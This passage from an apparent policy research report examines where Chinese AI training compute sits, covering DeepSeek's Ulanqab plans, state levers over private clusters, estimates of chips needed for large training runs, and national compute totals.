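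DeepSeek's job advertisements of April 2026 placed the posts in Ulanqab, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026), but the exact location is not public, according to *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the trade directory Data Center Map. The city's Chahar High-Tech Zone, where more than 30 companies have data centres, would be an obvious place to build, but no source puts DeepSeek there. DeepSeek also plans to rent space in other companies' facilities, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Chen's *中美搶攻AI算力高地*, so its chips could end up in several parts of the city.

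The regional rules give DeepSeek good reasons to choose the park. Under the 2024 policy, new data centres with 3,000 or more standard racks should "in principle" go inside the zone. At the official 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, the threshold is 7.5 megawatts, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a gigawatt. Officials apply the rule through "window guidance", informal instructions that are not legally binding but that companies seldom ignore. A company that builds elsewhere loses the policy's benefits.

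One of those benefits seems to suit a project like DeepSeek's. AI data centres that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000P can receive a renewable energy quota once they are running. The 160,000 Ascend chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants would supply about 80,000P. But the three-year policy ends in June 2027, and the first part of the site should open in late 2027 or early 2028, so DeepSeek would get the quota only if the regional government renews the offer.

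Whatever the answer for DeepSeek, companies have already built private data centres inside the network's zones. In late 2024 a planning committee in Horinger approved the design of a centre for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes a first phase with four data-centre buildings, a substation and 100 megawatts for racks. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, also places Huawei Cloud's Ulanqab centre inside the hub. When the first phase of another private campus opened in Ulanqab in August 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times cited it and DeepSeek's plan as evidence of the country's "institutional advantages" in AI (*Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026)). The state press thus treats private data centres in a hub as part of the programme's success.

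### How the state can influence private clusters

The state has considerable power over clusters it neither owns nor schedules, because every data centre needs land and electricity. In 2021, for example, Shanghai required companies that wanted to build a data centre to propose one of 18 to 30 megawatts and submit proof of demand, including customer contracts, and details of their shareholders and partners (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2021年拟新建数据中心项目的通知* (2021)). The city then published the projects whose energy use it would support. Officials who object to a tenant can therefore refuse a project before construction begins.

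Approval matters outside the hubs as well. Volcano Cloud, apparently another part of ByteDance's cloud business, is expanding a computing centre near Datong in Shanxi, which is outside the eight hubs. The expansion needed permission from the Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau, granted in *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), for a substation and about 46 kilometres of power lines that run partly through a protected area. The substation's two working transformers can supply up to 300 megawatts, enough to run about 200,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each, though the buildings will probably hold many ordinary servers too.

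Low electricity prices are the most valuable incentive for a large site. Wang puts the price in Ulanqab at 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to United Daily News' *大陸資料中心西移*. Compared with the half a yuan assumed earlier for industrial power, that would save a one-gigawatt site running at full load 1.3 to 1.6 billion yuan a year, or roughly $200 million to $240 million. Local governments have used power discounts to favour Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres, but not for those using foreign chips.

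That discount matters much more to DeepSeek's Ascend site than to a company using smuggled Blackwells. The 256 chips in Qingyang would use perhaps 2 million yuan of electricity a year, while Moonshot's reported rent comes to 144 million yuan a year if the contracts run for three years. A company paying that much for chips would not give them up to halve its power bill.

Compute vouchers, which let companies or researchers buy computing time with government money, are smaller still. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to Lian. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 430 H800s for a year. The money could help a start-up fine-tune a model, but it would pay for less than six days of Zhipu's research computing. Cities outside the hubs make similar offers to attract AI companies. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe subsidies for computing and electricity in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi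 province.

The limits on foreign chips are likely to matter more. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel their orders. If the report is right, labs that want to train on Nvidia chips have a strong reason to avoid new state-funded centres, which can't install them. The policy would then push the best Nvidia clusters into private data centres.

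The central government also controls the legal supply of chips. Customs can stop shipments, and the planning agency approves each purchase of H200s, so officials have a list of who bought how many. That list doesn't include smuggled chips, and neither agency directly controls a server in Malaysia. Officials can still put pressure on the company that rents the server, because its staff, offices and other data centres are in China.

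### What the network's records would show

An overseer with all of the network's records but no others would see which providers had connected to its platforms, how much capacity they offered, which customers had bought computing time and when their jobs ran. Records from the hubs would add figures on racks, occupancy and energy use. This would be enough to find empty data centres, and might reveal an unknown company booking thousands of chips at once.

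The overseer would miss most of the activity described earlier in this report. High-Flyer scheduled Fire-Flyer 2 with its own software, so no platform would have logged its jobs. A private contract between Alibaba and Moonshot would appear only if Alibaba connected that cluster and settled the rental through a platform. Chips rented in Indonesia or Thailand would be missing too. For jobs that did appear, an identifier and chip-hours wouldn't distinguish pre-training a frontier model from running a large batch of inference.

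Small clusters of fast chips are particularly easy to overlook. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, which would draw about 5 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. Inner Mongolia's siting rule begins at 7.5 megawatts, so this cluster would fall below it, as would Fire-Flyer 2 at about 3 megawatts. Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips would draw about 75 megawatts, ten times the threshold. Rules based on size are therefore much more likely to cover training on Ascend chips than training on American ones, including any smuggled chips. A Blackwell cluster could also occupy part of a much larger building, and the records would show only the building.

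Other parts of the Chinese state hold some of the missing information. Land offices and grid companies know about the buildings, the planning agency knows about legal chip purchases, and credit registries can list individual servers pledged as collateral for a loan, as they did in Qingyang. An overseer who combined these records could probably locate most large clusters inside China, but would still have to ask the company or inspect the machines to learn which model a cluster was training.

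## Does frontier training depend on a handful of private clusters?

That depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 used, needs about 3,750 H800s for 90 days. About ten Chinese companies appear to own or rent that much computing power. A run ten times larger needs about 37,500 H800s for the same period. Only a few known sites have close to that many, and no Chinese lab has reported a run of that size.

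### How many chips a run needs

Both numbers are based on the assumption that each H800 runs as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3, at 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table converts this to other chips. The last row uses the speed implied by Meituan's own figures, and the other rows use the same share of peak speed that DeepSeek's H800s reached on V3.

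| Chip | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 or H200 | 3,750 | 37,500 |
| B300 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| H20 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Meituan's Chinese chips, at their actual speed | 22,000 | 220,000 |

The 90-day limit is a convention. A lab willing to wait a year could finish a 10^26 run on about 9,200 H800s, though its rivals would probably have released better models by then.

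*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If a lab spread all of that computing over a year, a 10^25 model would need about 4,600 H800s, only slightly more than the final run needs, but the cluster would be busy all year.

### How large are Chinese and American runs?

Moonshot's K3 is probably the largest known Chinese training run. Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion training tokens as for LongCat and estimates that K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to 9,000 H800s running for 90 days. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or fewer than 1,300 H800s over the same period. Even K3's estimated total is only about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training runs.

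American companies passed K3's training compute two years earlier. At V3's rate per GPU-hour, the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B come to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Most American labs no longer publish such figures, but the size of their clusters gives a rough idea. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2019 and 2025 the fastest company-owned clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. The largest site today is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. A tenth of it could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are of the same order of magnitude.

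The gap in model quality is much smaller than the gap in training compute, partly because Chinese labs use mixture-of-experts designs. A lab can therefore compete near the frontier with a 10^25 FLOP training run, at least for now.

### Which clusters are large enough?

Several of the largest candidates are recent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and 170 megawatts of power. Epoch AI bases these estimates mainly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. Three buildings were operating by August 2026, and the newest supplies about half of the total.

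Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a site in Hebei province that Alibaba owns and probably uses itself. The site has about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which would be more than 200,000 chips if they are H20s, as Epoch AI believes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, Tencent went abroad for faster chips, signing a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s.

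The table compares these sites with the clusters described in earlier sections. The third column assumes V3's efficiency and a single network linking all the chips.

| Cluster or site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 12,288 older Nvidia GPUs | 3,800 | 1.0 × 10^25 | ByteDance may have retired some of them |
| Baidu, 30,000 Kunlun chips | about 3,900 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Conversion is an average for all Kunlun chips |
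| INF Tech in Indonesia | 5,800 | 1.5 × 10^25 | New American rule on renting |
| ByteDance and Tencent, H200s | 10,000 each | 2.7 × 10^25 each | Chips may not share a network |
| Meituan | 17,000 to 40,000 | 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Actual speed was much lower |
| Alibaba in Zhangbei | 32,000 | 8.5 × 10^25 | H20s are poor training chips |
| Tencent in Japan | 37,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Number of sites unknown; new American rule |
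| Huawei in Horinger | 81,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Chips are in several buildings; users unknown |
| VNET campus in Ulanqab | 123,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Possibly ByteDance's; use unknown |

Meituan's range is wide because the chip type is in dispute. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an H800, and Cunningham concludes that they were Ascend 910Bs, which are about a third as fast as an H100. Meituan may instead have used 910Cs and counted each as two devices. Either way, its own figures imply that 50,000 accelerators would complete only about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

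Every cluster in the table reaches 10^25 on paper. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably reached it too, with a few thousand Blackwells each, and Zhipu and MiniMax could afford to rent enough computing power to do so. At this size, Chinese frontier training doesn't depend on a handful of clusters. Most of the operators are private companies, but there are enough of them that losing one or two wouldn't stop the others.

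At 10^26 FLOP the list shrinks to four, counting Meituan at the top of its range. Only the Tencent deal has Nvidia chips, and its supplier now needs an American licence. The other three rely on Ascend chips or something similar. If Huawei's Horinger site ran at the 7% to 15% of peak speed that Meituan's figures suggest, it would complete only 4 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The VNET campus might just reach 10^26, but only if one company could use all of it.

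The size of a training run also affects where its cluster can go. A cluster of H800s for a 10^25 run draws about 5 megawatts, so it fits in part of an ordinary data centre. A cluster for a 10^26 run draws about 50 megawatts, or more with Ascends, and would need a large site with its own power supply. Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab are in hubs of the state-coordinated network, which offer such sites. The state therefore has more influence over where the next, larger runs take place, even if private companies own the chips.

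### What the datasets leave out

Lists of known clusters are a poor guide to how much computing power China has. Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that China had 15% of their combined speed, compared with 75% for the United States. The Chinese systems came to 110,000 H100-equivalents. Because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, Pilz and colleagues think the real totals are probably five to ten times higher.

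The dataset also favours large systems. It includes a system only if, when that system started up, it had at least 1% of the speed of the leading one. By March 2025, that meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents, which DeepSeek's V3 cluster would barely have met. Measured against Colossus 2, the threshold would be almost 15,000, which would probably exclude the clusters on which DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models.

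The ownership figures in *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) don't apply to China specifically. Companies' share of the world's AI computing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, but American companies dominate that total. Governments also publish more about their systems than companies do, which makes the public share look larger than it is. Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries one by one, because *GPU Clusters* anonymises them and rounds their specifications.

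Epoch AI has since replaced this dataset with one that relies more on satellite images and permits. In September 2026 the new dataset covered 86 sites and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, about 44% of global AI computing power. Only three of the sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what can be verified from open sources. Satellite images are best for finding new buildings with large cooling systems, and would probably miss a few thousand Blackwells in an existing building.

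### How much does China have, and who holds it?

Estimates of China's total AI compute range from under 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mainly because they count different things. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS (788,000P), or about 788,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million overall.

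| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, scaled up | 0.55 to 1.1 million | AI supercomputers in China, March 2025 |
| Official figure, from Tao | 0.79 million | Declared AI capacity, June 2025 |
| Epoch AI | about 2 million | Chips acquired by the end of 2025, including smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk, counting supply | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | The same sources, plus chips rented abroad |
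| ChinaTalk, counting demand | 2.8 million (range 1.9 to 5.6 million) | Chips needed for China's estimated workloads |

ChinaTalk's supply estimate consists of about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese chips and just over a million of chips rented abroad. Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's figure.

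Two ChinaTalk writers worked separately and were surprised to get the same total. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the demand estimate assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. If 10% are in use, that estimate doubles, and if 30% are, it falls to 1.9 million.

The number of smuggled chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its list of alleged cases counts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were Blackwells. If Nvidia has really found them, the list's total would fall by about two-fifths. Rented chips are even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, but the upper figure includes everything that might be available to rent, and King considers the lower one more likely.

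These totals are all modest by American standards. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but doesn't say how many fewer. China's chips must also serve hundreds of other companies, government agencies and universities.

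The share held by the largest Chinese companies is less certain than the total, and the best evidence for it is orders from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs were legally delivered to China that year. ByteDance and Tencent would have received almost half of them if they got all the chips Omdia estimates they ordered. Alibaba's Zhangbei site alone would hold about 14% of the H20s that ChinaTalk thinks China bought.

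Comparable figures for 2026 aren't public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all Chinese buyers in a single category and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI has more precise figures for American companies, five of which owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China's market is probably similarly concentrated, but the 2024 orders cover only one year and leave out Chinese chips.

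### Private owners or cloud landlords?

The evidence supports a mixture of two arrangements. In one, a few companies own the clusters and train only their own models, so frontier training depends on those companies. In the other, a few cloud companies rent clusters to many labs, so there can be many frontier labs even though there are few clusters.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a lab that owns its cluster. The platform companies also seem to keep many of their chips for themselves. TechIntelPro, summarising an Omdia report, writes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent used their H20s mainly for internal projects, such as training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, and offered few of them to cloud customers. H20s were most of what these companies could legally buy in 2024, so this is a serious objection to the idea that they mainly rent out their computing power.

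The start-ups' accounts support the view that labs depend on companies that rent them computing. MiniMax and Zhipu rent nearly all of theirs, and Moonshot appears to do the same. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the job advertisements of six leading companies, including one from Moonshot for someone to procure cloud computing. Alibaba supplies both MiniMax and, reportedly, Moonshot, so a decision or a shortage at Alibaba could affect at least two frontier labs besides its own Qwen team.

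This may not last. Wu and colleagues also found MiniMax hiring people to build its own data centres, which would help explain the sudden increase in its property and equipment in 2026. Moonshot advertised for staff to combine rented cloud capacity with its own computing centres. Job advertisements indicate a company's plans but not how many chips it will buy. But if several start-ups follow DeepSeek, more companies will own clusters, and the largest cloud companies will matter less.

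### Can a lab combine scattered sites?

A third possibility is that labs assemble computing power from many places. China's chips are scattered. According to Epoch AI, one vendor of smuggled chips told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000. A lab buying 300 H100s at a time would need about 13 orders for a 10^25 run. This approach depends on whether chips in different places can work on the same run.

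Some kinds of training work are hard to split between cities. V3, for example, has 58 layers with experts and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. If a lab put half of every layer's experts in another city, the link would have to carry about 30 terabits a second in each direction to keep up with V3's training speed, even if the software sent each token across only once per layer.

If each city instead held complete copies of the model, sending gradients between cities would take only about half a terabit a second, a sixtieth as much. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way across several data centres, keeping each copy of the model within one group of chips. Moonshot reportedly linked two cloud providers' data centres for K3. The approach is practical for a company with a few large sites and fast links between them.

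Dozens of small lots of chips would be hard to combine for frontier training. A copy of K2 needed 256 GPUs, and a larger model needs more, so a batch of 200 chips may not hold even one copy. The chips would also have to be similar. Cunningham notes that accelerators from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and he finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Small or mixed lots are still useful for experiments and inference.

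According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, the Future Network Test Facility, a research network that links 40 Chinese cities, reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and its article doesn't establish what kind of job produced this figure. A job that rarely exchanges data could reach 98% over almost any network, so the figure is weak evidence that the facility could pre-train a model like V3 efficiently.

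A lab can train a model at a site abroad without connecting that site to anything in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips they rent abroad for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader objected that latency is no obstacle, which is true if the whole run takes place at the foreign site. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way in Southeast Asia. American law is now the greater obstacle, though the reader also mentions Chinese limits on sending user data abroad.

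### Does serving users take chips from training?

Serving users takes chips away from training, but less than the totals suggest, because the two jobs increasingly use different chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 128,000 for training. It assumes that training clusters train for about four months a year and can switch to inference between runs. DeepSeek moves some servers from inference to training every night, when fewer people use its models.

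Labs can free Nvidia chips for training by serving users on Chinese chips. In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300 is about three times as fast as an Ascend 950DT at inference, but eight to ten times as fast at training. A lab that moves one GB300 from inference to training would therefore need about three 950DTs to replace it, while matching its training speed would take eight to ten.

DeepSeek may already be doing this. In a leaked transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates this would be enough for the company's current inference and much of its post-training, but doesn't say who made the allocation. If a government body made it, and not Huawei, the state would already be supporting DeepSeek's training indirectly by freeing up its Nvidia chips.

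The best chips are still scarce in China. ChinaTalk notes that training needs H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so China can have enough computing power for inference but not for training. It estimates that all Chinese training, including experiments, uses about 298 million H100-hours a year. A single 10^26 FLOP run would take about 81 million, so that total would cover fewer than four such runs a year. But ChinaTalk based its estimate on runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and the platform companies could do a larger run if they took chips from their other work.
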